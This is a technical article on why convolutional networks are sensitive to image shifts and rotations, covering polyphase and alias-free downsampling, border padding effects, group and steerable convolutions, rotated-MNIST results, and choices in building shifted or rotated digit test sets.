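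It compares the sets and keeps the one with the largest norm, the square root of the sum of the squared values. In the running example, the maxima 0 1 1 1 0 split into 0 1 0 and 1 1. The second set has the larger norm, and its sum is 2. After the shift, the maxima are 0 0 1 1 1, which split into 0 1 1 and 0 1. Now the first set has the larger norm, and its sum is again 2. An image splits into four sets for a stride of 2, and s² for a stride of s.

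The original and shifted images yield the same selected values, apart from a possible shift of the whole set. This remains true after ReLU and through the later layers to the global pooling. The method has no weights to train and works even in an untrained network. It can fail only if two sets have exactly the same norm, which affected at most 10 of 50,000 ImageNet images in Chaman and Dokmanić's tests.

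On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 with this method was 100% consistent, compared with 90.88% for the ordinary version, and its accuracy rose from 91.96% to 93.97%. In these tests, both the shifts and the layers' padding wrapped around. With ordinary zero-padding and shifts made by cropping, consistency was only 95.12%, and the remaining failures came from the borders.

*Learnable Polyphase Sampling for Shift Invariant and Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2022) replaces the largest-norm rule with one learned from data along with the rest of the network. In *Shift-Equivariant Complex-Valued Convolutional Neural Networks*, Gabot, Lim and colleagues (2025) explain that the score such a rule gives each set of values must not change when the set shifts. A small network with global pooling at the end and no downsampling meets this condition, so it can compute the scores. Gabot, Lim and colleagues also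 extended the method to radar images, whose pixels are complex numbers.

### Alias-free networks and recent results

Polyphase sampling does not guarantee invariance to half-pixel shifts, because such a shift produces new values instead of moving the old ones to another grid. Alias-free designs address this by preventing aliasing in both the nonlinearities and the downsampling. *Alias-Free Convnets* (2023) introduced such a network.

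An alias-free nonlinearity works in three steps. The layer first interpolates the feature map onto a finer grid. It then applies the nonlinearity, which creates new high frequencies, and the finer grid can represent more of these than the original could. Finally, it filters out the frequencies that the original grid cannot represent and returns to that grid. Some aliasing remains with ReLU, because its sharp corner creates frequencies with no upper limit. The frequencies a polynomial creates do have an upper limit (squaring a signal, for example, at most doubles its highest frequency), so a fine enough grid can represent them all.

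Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, applied this approach to a vision transformer, a network that divides the image into patches and uses attention to combine information from all of them. In a transformer named XCiT, they replaced each part that was not equivariant. Polynomial nonlinearities made the network much less accurate, so they kept a smooth function similar to ReLU and accepted a little aliasing.

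*Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments* (Singh, Bosilj and Cielniak, March 2026) instead uses the image content to set the position of the grid. Each downsampling layer finds the largest value in its input, describes the input as a combination of smooth wave-like functions centred on that point, and rebuilds it from them at a lower resolution. When the image shifts, the largest value and the functions shift with it, so the rebuilt map stays the same. Because each such layer's output is invariant, the network does not need global pooling to remove the digit's position.

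The table gives shift consistency from both studies. "New method" means the alias-free design for the XCiT networks and Gaussian-Hermite sampling for ResNet-18.

| Network and data | Shift | Ordinary | Adaptive polyphase | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-Nano, ImageNet | Whole pixels | 83.7% | 100% | 99.2% |
| XCiT-Nano, ImageNet | Half pixels | 82.0% | 87.5% | 98.7% |
| XCiT-Small, ImageNet | Whole pixels | 91.4% | 100% | 99.5% |
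| XCiT-Small, ImageNet | Half pixels | 89.8% | 94.0% | 99.4% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Whole pixels | 90.88% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | Whole pixels | 84.35% | 100% | 100% |

The 2020 method was already perfect for whole-pixel shifts, and the newer ones mainly add tolerance of half-pixel shifts or higher accuracy. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 reached 95.54% accuracy with Gaussian-Hermite sampling and 94.48% with polyphase sampling. The abstract of the 2026 paper also claims 100% consistency on rotated MNIST digits, but the paper reports only accuracy for that dataset (98.82%).

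All the figures in the table come from wrap-around shifts. These are artificial for photographs, because part of the scene jumps to the opposite side. For a digit on a large blank canvas, a wrap-around shift is the same as an ordinary translation until some ink crosses the edge, so the results may apply better to MNIST than to photographs. The guarantees still hold only if the network's layers also wrap around. Michaeli and Soudry also tried shifts made by cropping, and their network kept a higher worst-case accuracy than the other transformers they tested.

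These repairs require more computing time. The ordinary XCiT-Small took 69 hours to train, the version with polyphase sampling took 98 hours, and the alias-free version took 487 hours. In a speed test by Singh and colleagues, both polyphase and Gaussian-Hermite sampling took about ten times as long as ordinary max pooling. MNIST images are so small that an experimenter can often leave out downsampling, which avoids aliasing for whole-pixel shifts without any special layers.

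### How a filter can detect the border

Image borders affect translation invariance even without downsampling. A 3×3 filter whose weights are all 1 gives a response of 9 in the interior of an image whose pixels are all 1. If the layer pads its input with zeros, the filter covers three zeros when centered on an edge pixel and five when centered on a corner pixel, so the response drops to 6 at the edges and 4 at the corners even though the image is uniform.

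On MNIST the background is usually zero, so the zeros that pad the first layer's input match it. They no longer match if the pixel values are rescaled so that the background is nonzero. A positive bias can cause a similar mismatch at the next layer. If it gives blank regions a constant positive response, the zeros around that layer's input form a visible frame.

A filter can also reveal position on a black background. Kayhan and van Gemert showed this with a network that had only one convolutional layer, with a single 5×5 filter and zero-padding, followed by ReLU and global max pooling. They trained it to classify whether an image patch was in the top left or the bottom right of a black image. The network classified every image correctly, even though the patch was identical in both positions and a translation-invariant network could only have guessed.

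For example, a filter applied to a four-value signal might copy the value to the right of each position, so that y(u) = x(u + 1). For the input 0 0 0 1, the output is 0 0 1 0, with a maximum of 1. For the input 1 0 0 0, the response would fall one place to the left of the feature map, so the output is 0 0 0 0, with a maximum of 0. Global max pooling discards the position of a response, but its result still depends on where the 1 is in the input, because that determines whether the feature map contains a response at all.

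Image borders break translation invariance because the filter applies fewer of its weights to pixels near the border than to interior pixels. With a 3×3 filter and one ring of zeros, which keeps the output the same size as the input, an interior pixel is multiplied by all nine weights as the filter slides over it, but a corner pixel is multiplied by only four. Without padding, a corner pixel is multiplied by only one. With two rings of zeros, every pixel is multiplied by all nine weights, and the output is one pixel larger than the input on each side. Kayhan and van Gemert call this full convolution.

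They compared these options on a task in which absolute position should not matter. Each image showed a red and a green block side by side, and a four-layer network had to decide which was on the left. In the training images, the blocks were always near the top for one class and near the bottom for the other. One test set followed this pattern, and a second reversed it.

| Padding | Accuracy, positions as in training | Accuracy, positions reversed |
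|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| Zeros, output keeps its size | 99.8% | 8.4% |
| Wrap-around | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| Zeros, full convolution | 89.7% | 89.7% |

The first two networks had learned to use height in the image instead of the order of the colours, and were almost always wrong when the heights were reversed. Wrap-around padding and full convolution removed this shortcut, but the networks that used them scored lower on the ordinary test set. Someone who looked only at that test would have chosen one of the networks that relied on position.

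Position is less useful as a shortcut on plain MNIST, because digits of every class sit in the centre. Training is therefore unlikely to favour filters that detect the border, and border effects on MNIST are probably mostly accidental. They can still occur when a test moves digits close to an edge. According to *Padding Aware Neurons* (2023), most networks trained with fixed padding, such as zeros, are likely to contain some units that respond specifically to it.

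### How border effects reach the interior

Padding affects only the outermost ring of a single 3×3 layer's output. The next layer carries the effect one position further in, and downsampling makes each such step span more pixels of the original image. In a network that alternates padded 3×3 convolutions with 2×2 pooling, padding affects the responses in a border strip 4 pixels wide after two stages, 8 after three and 32 after five.

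Those responses also have large receptive fields, so they can combine information about the border with information about an object some distance away. Kayhan and van Gemert tested the range of this effect by adding ever wider black borders around images like those in the patch task. A trained ResNet-18 could still tell the two locations apart with a border of 128 pixels. No pixel in a standard 224×224 ImageNet image is more than 112 pixels from an edge, so the effect can cover the whole image. BagNet-33, whose receptive field is limited to 33×33 pixels, succeeded only near the border.

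In a small MNIST network, border effects extend a much shorter distance into the image. With two stages of convolution and pooling, the network's padding can affect the response to a digit only if the digit comes within about seven pixels of the edge. A larger canvas with 22 free pixels on each side of the digit keeps it far enough from the border for most moderate shifts. An ordinary 28×28 image has a margin of about four pixels, so the padding can affect the response even to a centred digit.

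Downsampling can also make a network use the padding on one side of an image but not the other. Suppose a 3×3 filter moves across a 224-pixel row with a stride of 2 and one zero of padding at each end. Its first position includes the zero on the left, but its last covers the final three pixels and misses the zero on the right. In *Mind the Pad*, Alsallakh, Miglani and colleagues found that this imbalance made the average learned filter lopsided. Enlarging the input to 225 pixels let the filter use both zeros, which produced symmetric filters, higher accuracy and better shift invariance. A 64-pixel canvas has the same imbalance in networks that downsample this way, since the widths 64, 32 and 16 are all even.

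Zero-padding also leaves visible lines in the feature maps. *Mind the Pad* (2020) shows that these lines grow stronger and more uneven with depth in the average feature maps of a ResNet-18 for 20 random inputs. Wrap-around padding and mirror padding, which reflects the image at its edge, largely prevented the lines.

Fixing the border handling and fixing the downsampling both improve consistency, and the gains partly add up. Kayhan and van Gemert tested a ResNet-34 on a 200-class subset of ImageNet, using diagonal shifts of up to 64 pixels. Consistency was 87.62% for the ordinary network, 89.21% with Zhang's blur, 90.12% with full convolution and 91.53% with both. Full convolution made a ResNet-50 about 15% slower to train.

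### When zero-padding makes a network equivariant

*Deep Convolutional Neural Networks with Zero-Padding* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proves that zero-padding makes a stack of convolutions translation-equivariant, and that without padding, equivariance can fail when a pattern lies at the edge of the input. These results seem to contradict the account above.

Their proof uses full convolution on a one-dimensional signal with a single channel, and every layer has a stride of 1. Each layer adds enough zeros for every input value to be multiplied by every filter weight, so if the filter has s + 1 weights, the output is s places longer than the input. After L layers, an input of length d has grown to d + Ls. The usual padding instead keeps the output the same size as the input.

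In the four-value example, full convolution adds a position to the left of the first one. The response to 1 0 0 0 is then inside the feature map, and the maximum is 1 for both inputs. Each layer enlarges the map enough to hold every response, so none is lost at the border, however many layers there are. This agrees with Kayhan and van Gemert's experiment, in which full convolution gave the same accuracy whether or not the positions were reversed.

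The equivariance proof covers only convolutions without biases or nonlinearities. If a positive bias gives the blank background a positive response, the zeros that the next layer adds around the border differ from that background, and a pattern near the edge can again produce different responses from one in the middle. Full convolution keeps responses from being cut off but does not remove every border effect.

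Han and colleagues also prove an invariance result under a further assumption. Their pooling keeps evenly spaced values from a chosen starting point, and the output stays the same only if that starting point moves by the same amount as the pattern. An ordinary network has a fixed starting point and no information about how far the pattern has moved. Adaptive polyphase sampling avoids a similar problem by choosing its grid based on the values themselves.

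## Why convolutional networks are sensitive to rotation

A convolutional layer slides its filters across the image but keeps them in a fixed orientation. Shifting a digit only moves its patterns to new positions, but rotating it also changes the patterns relative to the filters, so the filters' responses change in value as well as in position. Rotation would have this effect even in a network with no downsampling and no image borders.

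### The rotation identity

Let R be a rotation about the position u = 0. After the rotation, position u holds the value that used to sit at R⁻¹u, so (Rx)(u) = x(R⁻¹u). A filter turns in the same way, so (Rw)(v) = w(R⁻¹v). Assume for now that R is a multiple of 90 degrees, which puts every pixel exactly on another pixel. Filtering the rotated image gives

((Rx)⋆w)(u) = Σ_v (Rx)(u + v) w(v), by the definition of the layer,

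= Σ_v x(R⁻¹u + R⁻¹v) w(v), by the definition of the rotation,

= Σ_v x(R⁻¹u + v) w(Rv), by writing v for R⁻¹v,

= Σ_v x(R⁻¹u + v) (R⁻¹w)(v), by the definition of a turned filter,

= (x⋆R⁻¹w)(R⁻¹u), which is the layer's formula at position R⁻¹u,

= (R(x⋆R⁻¹w))(u), by the definition of the rotation again.

In short,

(Rx)⋆w = R(x⋆R⁻¹w).

Applying a filter w to a rotated image gives the same result as applying w, rotated the opposite way, to the original image and then rotating the feature map. Cohen and Welling derive this identity alongside the one for translation. The two identities differ because rotating an image turns the offsets between the filter's centre and the surrounding pixels, while shifting it doesn't change them.

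Rotation equivariance would require (Rx)⋆w = R(x⋆w). This holds for every image only if R⁻¹w = w, meaning that the filter looks the same after the rotation. A 3×3 filter unchanged by a quarter turn has three free weights instead of nine: one for the centre, one shared by the four corners and one shared by the four sides. Such a filter responds equally to vertical and horizontal strokes.

Global pooling does not help. It removes the outer R, because the average and maximum of a feature map don't depend on where its values are, but the turned filter remains:

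pool((Rx)⋆w) = pool(x⋆R⁻¹w).

The head therefore receives the value that a different filter would have produced on the upright digit, and multiplies it by a weight learned for the output of w.

### A stroke and its quarter turn

A 7×7 image is blank except for a vertical stroke of 1s in the middle, three pixels long and one pixel wide. A 3×3 filter whose rows are all (−1, 0, 1) subtracts the pixels on its left from those on its right, so it responds to vertical edges. Without padding, the feature map is 5×5. The table gives its values before ReLU for the original stroke and for the same stroke after a quarter turn.

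| Row | Vertical stroke | Horizontal stroke |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 1 0 −1 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 |
| 2 | 0 2 0 −2 0 | 1 1 0 −1 −1 |
| 3 | 0 3 0 −3 0 | 1 1 0 −1 −1 |
| 4 | 0 2 0 −2 0 | 1 1 0 −1 −1 |
| 5 | 0 1 0 −1 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 |

After ReLU, the vertical stroke gives a maximum of 3 and a total of 9, while the horizontal stroke gives a maximum of 1 and a total of 6. The horizontal stroke's total comes entirely from its left end, because the responses at the right end are negative and ReLU sets them to zero. Global max pooling and global average pooling therefore each pass different values to the head for the two strokes. The gap between the totals grows with stroke length. For 15-pixel strokes in a large enough image, the totals are 45 and 6.

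The identity explains the right-hand map. Turning the filter by 90 degrees gives a horizontal-edge filter. On the original vertical stroke, that filter would produce the same values as in the right-hand map, but with the map turned by 90 degrees.

If the network also has that horizontal-edge filter, the turned stroke activates it strongly. Cohen and Welling point out that when a network learns rotated copies of one filter, the stack of their feature maps is equivariant even though no single map is. Ordinary training on upright digits does little to encourage complete sets of copies, but training on rotated digits may produce them. *Revisiting Data Augmentation for Rotational Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) offers this as a possible reason why an all-convolutional network can learn rotated digits well even though it is not equivariant to rotation.

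### Why small angles do little damage

A quarter turn is an extreme case, and smaller rotations have less effect. A smooth edge filter measures how steeply the brightness changes from left to right, and its response to a long straight edge is proportional to the cosine of the edge's angle from vertical. Turning a vertical edge by 10 degrees reduces the response by 1.5%. The first 30 degrees remove 13% of the original response, the next 30 another 37%, and the last 30 the remaining 50%.

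Filters that match finer patterns lose their response at smaller rotations. If a filter responds to a line nine pixels long and one pixel wide, a turn of 15 degrees moves each end of the line by about one pixel, which is enough to take the ends off the filter's positive weights. Units in later layers respond to larger patterns, whose outer parts move farther in the same turn. Ink ten pixels from the centre of a digit moves by 0.9 pixels when the digit turns by 5 degrees, 2.6 pixels at 15 degrees and 14 pixels at 90. Pooling over small blocks can absorb some of a one-pixel movement, but not a movement across half the image.

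The natural slant of handwriting also helps at small angles, because the unmodified MNIST training images already include leaning strokes, although they include no 7 lying on its side. *No Routing Needed Between Capsules* (2020), which describes a high-accuracy MNIST classifier, extended this variation by rotating half of the training images by up to 30 degrees in either direction.

### Rotations that miss the pixel grid

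Most rotations do not map pixels onto pixels. When an image rotates by 45 degrees, the new value at position (2, 2), measured from the centre, should come from position (2.83, 0) in the original, where there is no pixel. Interpolation usually fills in the value with a weighted average of the nearest pixels, here 0.17 · x(2, 0) + 0.83 · x(3, 0). Averaging blurs thin strokes, so a rotated digit differs from the original in sharpness as well as angle.

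Rotating a filter also moves its weights off the pixel grid. A corner weight of a 3×3 filter lies 1.41 pixels from the centre, and a 45-degree turn puts it between two grid positions. Weiler and Cesa (2019), in *General E(2)-Equivariant Steerable CNNs*, note that equivariance on a square grid can be exact only for the grid's own symmetries, which are quarter turns and reflections. *Image-to-Image Translation Framework Embedded with Rotation Symmetry Priors* (2026) gives a theorem about the remaining error. A rotation-equivariant layer is exactly equivariant on a continuous image, but sampling the image introduces an error that depends on the grid spacing.

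*REViT* (Zaheer, Holston and Park, 2026) tests a vision transformer designed to be equivariant to rotation by measuring the mean absolute difference between the features of a rotated image and the rotated features of the original. For quarter turns on MNIST digits, the difference was zero after the first layer and 0.000015 after the last block. For a version built for 45-degree steps, it was 0.0013 after the first layer and 0.018 after the last block. An ordinary vision transformer had differences of 0.31 and 0.44 on the same two sets of rotations, so even the 45-degree version was much closer to equivariance.

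Downsampling can make a network sensitive even to a quarter turn. In a row of 28 pixels, a layer with a stride of 2 that starts at position 1 keeps only the odd positions. A quarter turn moves some values from position 1, which the layer keeps, to position 28, which it discards.

### Filters that look the same at every angle

The identity suggests a direct remedy: using only filters with R⁻¹w = w. This holds at every angle only if each weight depends solely on its distance from the filter's centre, so the filter consists of rings of equal weights.

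The drawback of ring filters is that none of them can detect a direction. Weiler and Cesa compared 57 networks on digits at random angles, adjusting the networks' widths to keep the number of parameters similar. The network with ring filters misclassified 5.21% of the digits, compared with 2.87% for an ordinary convolutional network that also trained on rotated digits. On upright digits, the error rates were 3.98% and 0.91%, respectively.

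Larger filters make rings more useful. *SRE-Conv* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses filters of up to 9×9, a size that needs only six weights with rings instead of 81. It replaces strided convolutions with a pooling step to avoid the problem with strides described above. The network was tested on small medical images after training only on their original orientation. On chest X-rays for pneumonia, rotating the test images reduced an ordinary ResNet-18's accuracy from 93.3% to 77.4%, but the ring network's only from 90.6% to 90.2%. On pathology slides, the ring network's accuracy barely changed under rotation, but it was only 82.2% on the original images, against 89.5% for the ResNet-18. Du and colleagues say that their design failed on scans of organs, which always have the same anatomical orientation. *GMR-Conv* (2025) builds its rings from smooth Gaussian profiles, and its accuracy drops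 less at angles between the quarter turns.

### Group convolutions

Cohen and Welling's group convolution keeps directional filters and adds the missing copies. For each learned filter w, the first layer also applies Rw, R²w and R³w, where R is a quarter turn. This produces four feature maps,

y_k = x⋆Rᵏw, for k = 0, 1, 2, 3.

When the image turns, the rotation identity gives

(Rx)⋆Rᵏw = R(x⋆Rᵏ⁻¹w) = R y_{k−1}.

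Each map turns with the image and moves one place along in the set of four, with the last moving to first place. The layer is therefore equivariant, although the corresponding transformation of its output also reorders the maps. The maximum over all positions and all four maps is invariant. In the stroke example, the four maps have maxima of 3, 1, 3 and 1 for the vertical stroke and 1, 3, 1 and 3 for the horizontal one, so the overall maximum is 3 for both.

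Later layers receive the maps in sets of four, so their filters need a weight for each orientation as well as each position. With f for the input and ψ for the filter, the output at position u and orientation k is

y(u, k) = Σ_v Σ_j f(u + v, j) ψ(R⁻ᵏv, j − k),

where j − k wraps around after four. The filter can thus represent a relation between orientations, such as a vertical edge that meets a horizontal one to form a corner, and detect that corner in all four poses. ReLU preserves equivariance here too, as does a bias, provided that all four maps in a set use the same one.

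The extra orientations multiply the number of weights per filter by four. To compensate, Cohen and Welling halved the number of filters in each layer, which kept the number of parameters about the same but doubled the number of feature maps. The network therefore needs more computation and memory than an ordinary one with about as many parameters.

Cohen and Welling also tested when to discard orientation. On rotated digits, pooling over the four rotations only after the last convolution gave an error of 2.28%. Pooling after every layer gave 3.21%, presumably because later layers then receive the positions of edges without their directions. *On Making SE(2)-Invariant Networks Optimal* (2026) disputes the general lesson that a network should keep orientation until the end. It replaces equivariant features with invariant ones and reports similar or better accuracy with models typically two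 to three times smaller. If that result holds up, the higher error came from how Cohen and Welling discarded orientation, and better invariant features can avoid it.

### Steerable filters

Rotated copies at intermediate angles would normally require interpolating the filter. A steerable filter avoids this because a fixed set of basis filters can produce it at any angle. The simplest example is the smooth edge filter from above. If w_x measures the change in brightness from left to right and w_y the change from bottom to top, then the filter for angle θ is

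w_θ = cos θ · w_x + sin θ · w_y.

Convolution is linear, so the feature map for any angle is the same combination of two maps:

x⋆w_θ = cos θ · (x⋆w_x) + sin θ · (x⋆w_y).

More detailed patterns need more basis filters, whose weights rise and fall several times around the centre. The network learns how much of each basis filter to use.

Weiler and Cesa worked out every filter k that keeps a layer equivariant. Their condition is

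k(gv) = ρ_out(g) k(v) ρ_in(g)⁻¹

for each rotation or reflection g, where ρ_in and ρ_out describe how the values stored at one position change when the image turns. If those values are plain numbers that do not change, both factors equal 1 and the condition becomes k(gv) = k(v), which allows only ring filters. To use directional filters, the network must store values that have a direction themselves. Two numbers can represent an arrow, for example, which moves to a new position when the image turns and also turns on the spot.

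The condition constrains how a filter's weights vary around its centre but not how they vary with distance from it. Aliasing on the pixel grid imposes a further limit. The ring nearest the centre has only eight pixels and cannot represent a pattern that alternates rapidly around it, so Weiler and Cesa leave out basis filters that change rapidly around the ring when they are near the centre.

In Weiler and Cesa's comparison on rotated digits, the error fell from 2.87% for the ordinary network to 1.02% with four filter orientations, 0.84% with eight and 0.80% with twelve. Using sixteen or twenty orientations did not reduce it further. Networks designed for all angles, rather than a fixed set of orientations, did no better than 1.01%. The results varied considerably with the choice of nonlinearity, which in these networks must also respect the directions of the stored values. The theoretical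 advantage of covering every angle may therefore be lost in the nonlinearity.

### Polar coordinates

Another approach changes the image and leaves the convolution as it is. The image is resampled onto a grid with the angle φ around the centre along one axis and the distance r from the centre along the other. Rotating the original image by θ adds θ to every angle, so the resampled image shifts along the φ axis. An ordinary convolutional layer is equivariant to that shift.

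With 36 columns of 10 degrees each, a rotation of 30 degrees is a shift of three columns. The network should treat the first and last columns as neighbors, since 360 degrees is the same as zero. *Polar Transformer Networks* (2017) therefore pads the angle axis with values from the opposite end and uses zeros only for the distance axis. Many designs, including *RetinotopicNet* (2020), use log r instead of the distance r so that enlarging a digit also becomes a shift.

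The polar conversion still needs interpolation, and it samples the image unevenly. With 36 columns, neighbouring samples are less than a fifth of a pixel apart at a radius of one pixel, but more than two pixels apart at a radius of 14. More importantly, the result depends on the choice of centre. If the digit moves while the centre stays put, its polar image is distorted, so the network gains equivariance to rotation but loses equivariance to translation. *Learning Spatially Structured Image Transformations Using Planar Neural Networks* (2019) compared how well networks with the two layouts produced transformed images, and the polar one did better on rotation and scaling but worse on translation.

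Polar Transformer Networks first predict the object's centre and then convert the image to polar coordinates around that point. Standard MNIST digits are already centred, which makes them easy for a polar network, but the same network could do badly in a test that moves the digits.

### Error rates on rotated MNIST

Researchers usually compare these designs on rotated MNIST, a benchmark from 2007 in which each digit is rotated by a random angle between 0 and 360 degrees. It has 12,000 images for training and validation and 50,000 for testing, so networks train on far fewer examples than with ordinary MNIST.

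In the standard version of the test, the training digits are rotated too. All the results in the table, including RotEqNet's, come from this version. RotEqNet, from *Rotation equivariant vector field networks* (2016), applies each filter at many angles and keeps the strongest response and its direction. It reached an error of 1.01% by also using transformed copies of each test image.

| Year | Network | Error |
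|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Result from the paper that introduced the benchmark | 10.38% |
| 2012 | Best result before group convolutions | 3.98% |
| 2016 | Ordinary convolutional network, Cohen and Welling | 5.03% |
| 2016 | Group convolutions with four rotations, Cohen and Welling | 2.28% |
| 2016 | RotEqNet | 1.01% |
| 2019 | Steerable network with 16 rotations, Weiler and Cesa | 0.68% |
| 2026 | REViT with 12 rotations, Zaheer and colleagues | 0.99% |

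The 2019 result, which still appears to be the record, came from a wide network with large filters. That network also treated mirror images alike in all but its last layers. REViT has only about 100,000 parameters, and Zaheer and colleagues compared it mainly with small group-convolutional networks, which it beat. On 50,000 test images, the difference between 0.68% and 0.99% is about 150 digits.

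Part of the progress since 2016 is unrelated to equivariance. The ordinary network in Weiler and Cesa's comparison had an error rate of 2.87%, little more than half that of Cohen and Welling's ordinary network. Comparisons within one study are therefore more informative than the table as a whole. Within Weiler and Cesa's study, the gain from equivariance is still large, with the error rate falling from 2.87% to 0.80%.

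These results show how well a network can learn rotated digits, but a robustness test measures how well it handles rotation that appears only after training. *Differential invariants for SE(2)-equivariant networks* (2022) reports results on rotated test digits for networks trained with and without rotated digits. Its own network builds features from combinations of image derivatives that rotation leaves unchanged, such as how steeply the brightness changes, regardless of direction.

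| Network | Trained on rotated digits | Trained on upright digits |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolutional network | 5.03% | 67.9% |
| RotEqNet | 1.09% | 20% |
| Differential invariants | 1.62% | 2.49% |

The networks' error rates differ by less than four percentage points when they are trained on rotated digits and by more than 65 when they are trained on upright ones. The ranking also changes. RotEqNet has the lowest error when trained on rotated digits, but eight times the error of the differential-invariant network when trained on upright ones. RotEqNet is only approximately equivariant, and training on rotated digits can probably compensate for that. A low error on the standard benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a network would correctly classify digits at rotations absent from its training data.

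Data augmentation closes most of the gap for an ordinary network. Randomly rotating the same 12,000 upright digits during training cut the network's error from 67.9% to 6.12%. Building rotation into the network can work even better. *GC-LIF* (2026) compared a group-convolutional network trained only on upright images with an ordinary one trained on rotated images. The group network was clearly more accurate on three of five datasets and had a higher average accuracy on the other two, including MNIST. The test favoured the group network because it used only rotations from the set that network was built for.

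In *Tilt your Head*, Schmidt and Stober (2024) rotate the test image and leave the network, which was trained on upright images, unchanged. They try a range of rotations and use the network's output scores to pick the one that makes the image most like those it was trained on. High scores alone proved unreliable. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the network's confidence also rose for images turned by 90 degrees. Schmidt and Stober therefore smooth the confidence over neighbouring angles and look for a sharp peak.

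### When rotation should change the answer

Full invariance to rotation is undesirable for digits, because a 6 turned by 180 degrees looks like a 9. King, Mixon and colleagues use this example in *Transversal Pooling Neural Networks* (2026) to argue that a classifier should tolerate small rotations and respond to large ones. Weiler and Cesa note that a 2 and a 5 can also resemble each other after a half turn.

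Weiler and Cesa's results on upright digits show this effect, since rotation invariance has no benefit there to offset its harm. A network invariant to turns of 120 degrees had an error of 0.80%. The error was 0.99% for a network invariant to quarter turns, and therefore also to the half turn that makes a 6 look like a 9. Equivariance in the early layers still helped, because edges and curves occur at many angles even in upright digits. A network equivariant to 16 rotations in every layer had an error of 0.95%. The error fell to 0.75% when Weiler and Cesa dropped this constraint near the end of the network, so that the last layers could use the digit's orientation.

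The same pattern is stronger in photographs. *Benefit of Structured Representations* (2026) tested a convolutional network that is equivariant to quarter turns, with one head that keeps the orientation and another that discards it. Accuracy on cats and dogs was 71.4% with orientation and 63.8% without. On aircraft, it was 57.0% with orientation and 48.6% without. An ordinary network reached 56.1% on cats and dogs, but only 47.0% when trained on images rotated by multiples of 90 degrees.

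King and colleagues' design pools over a limited range of rotations, much as 2×2 pooling takes the maximum over a small block of positions instead of the whole feature map. The output is stable under small rotations but still depends on the approximate orientation. They tested the design on forecasting whether tropical cyclones would intensify, not on digits.

An upside-down 6 looks less like a 9 in handwriting than in print. The two digits make up about a fifth of MNIST, so a network that could not tell them apart at random angles would get roughly 10% of rotated MNIST wrong. The best networks get less than 1% wrong, so handwritten 6s and 9s must usually differ in something besides orientation, perhaps the curve of the stem. A network trained only on upright digits can classify them without learning this difference. If a robustness test turns a 6 upside down and keeps the label 6, the answer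 "9" counts as an error, even though many people would also give it.

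## Building test sets of shifted and rotated digits

To measure the effect of translation or rotation, a tester must choose the canvas size, the fill value for pixels that a digit leaves behind, and how far each digit moves or turns. The tester must also decide whether to report average or worst-case accuracy. These choices can change whether the same network seems robust.

### Canvas size

A 20×20 digit on the original 28×28 canvas has about four blank pixels on each side, but the exact margins vary by digit. *No Routing Needed Between Capsules* gives the example of a digit with 8 blank pixels on its left, 4 on its right, 5 above and 3 below. This digit can move eight pixels to the left, but moving it down by six would cut off its bottom three rows.

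Cutting off part of a digit can make it look like a different one. An 8 without its left side resembles a 3, and a 7 shifted too far left can look like a 1. If the network then classifies the 7 as a 1, the test counts an error even though a person might do the same. The researchers therefore measured the margins around each digit in their training images and never shifted the digit beyond them.

A larger canvas avoids the problem. Kozyra and Reinert used a 64×64 canvas, which adds (64 − 28)/2 = 18 pixels on each side, so the digit in the example could move 21 pixels in any direction without losing ink.

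Rotation needs much less room. When a 20×20 box turns about its centre, its corners trace a circle whose diameter is the box's diagonal, 20√2 ≈ 28.3 pixels. At 45 degrees, each corner extends only about 0.14 pixels beyond a 28-pixel canvas, and few handwritten digits have ink in the corners of the box. An off-centre digit can lose a little more. In the example above, the farthest corner of the digit's box is 10 pixels to the right of the image centre and 11 below it, so rotation can move it 0.9 pixels beyond the edge.

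On the original canvas, a digit can therefore be rotated to any angle and stay almost intact, but shifting it by more than about four pixels usually cuts off part of it. This makes tests that compare large translations with large rotations on this canvas uneven.

### Padding the training images too

Training images need the same canvas padding as test images, or the padding itself becomes a distribution shift. A network with a flattened head cannot accept the larger image. Global average pooling removes that restriction, but the padding still changes the network's features. If the blank regions produce no response and the network does not downsample, the sum of each feature map stays about the same while the number of positions grows from 784 to 4,096. Each average therefore drops to about a fifth of its former value, even if the digit has not moved. Kozyra and Reinert avoided this by padding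 the images before training.

Padding the training images also produces a different network, so the results may not apply to one trained on ordinary MNIST. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) found a large effect with photographs. To test whether cropping at the image border explained their networks' errors, they trained and tested further networks on images with black borders wide enough to prevent cropping. The table gives the share of images that the standard networks classified correctly under every translation or every rotation tried.

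| Dataset | Canvas | Translations | Rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Original | 66.17% | 24.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | Padded | 83.38% | 12.44% |
| ImageNet | Original | 60.42% | 44.98% |
| ImageNet | Padded | 28.03% | 23.81% |

On CIFAR-10, the padded canvas made translation look less harmful and rotation more harmful. On ImageNet, it made both look more harmful. Cropping was therefore not the main cause of the errors, except perhaps for translations on CIFAR-10. The results may not carry over to MNIST, since a photograph on a black canvas has a visible rectangular outline, unlike a digit on its own black background.

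### What fills the empty pixels

Moving an image to the right leaves an empty strip on its left, and rotating it leaves empty corners. The simplest rule is to fill these gaps with blank pixels, which match the background of an MNIST digit. The only artefact is then that any ink crossing the edge is lost.

This match depends on the order of the processing steps. Many experimenters rescale the pixel values to an average of zero, which makes the background negative. Filling the gap with zeros after that step would leave a grey strip. *Understanding when spatial transformer networks do not support invariance* (2020), which studies networks designed to straighten their own input, avoids this by rescaling the images after transforming them.

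With wrap-around filling, pixels that leave one side of the image reappear on the other. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), a comparison of how reliable networks' confidence is on shifted data, used this rule for MNIST. The code from Google Research (2024) shifts the digits right by 2 to 26 pixels, in steps of 2. No ink disappears, but a digit can split in two. A 14-pixel shift puts its left half at the right edge of the image and its right half at the left edge.

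Wrap-around also makes the larger shifts misleading. In a 28-pixel image, moving 26 pixels to the right is the same as moving 2 pixels to the left, so the digit is almost back where it started. The most severe shift is therefore 14 pixels, and if accuracy recovers between 14 and 26 pixels, the network has not become more tolerant of large translations.

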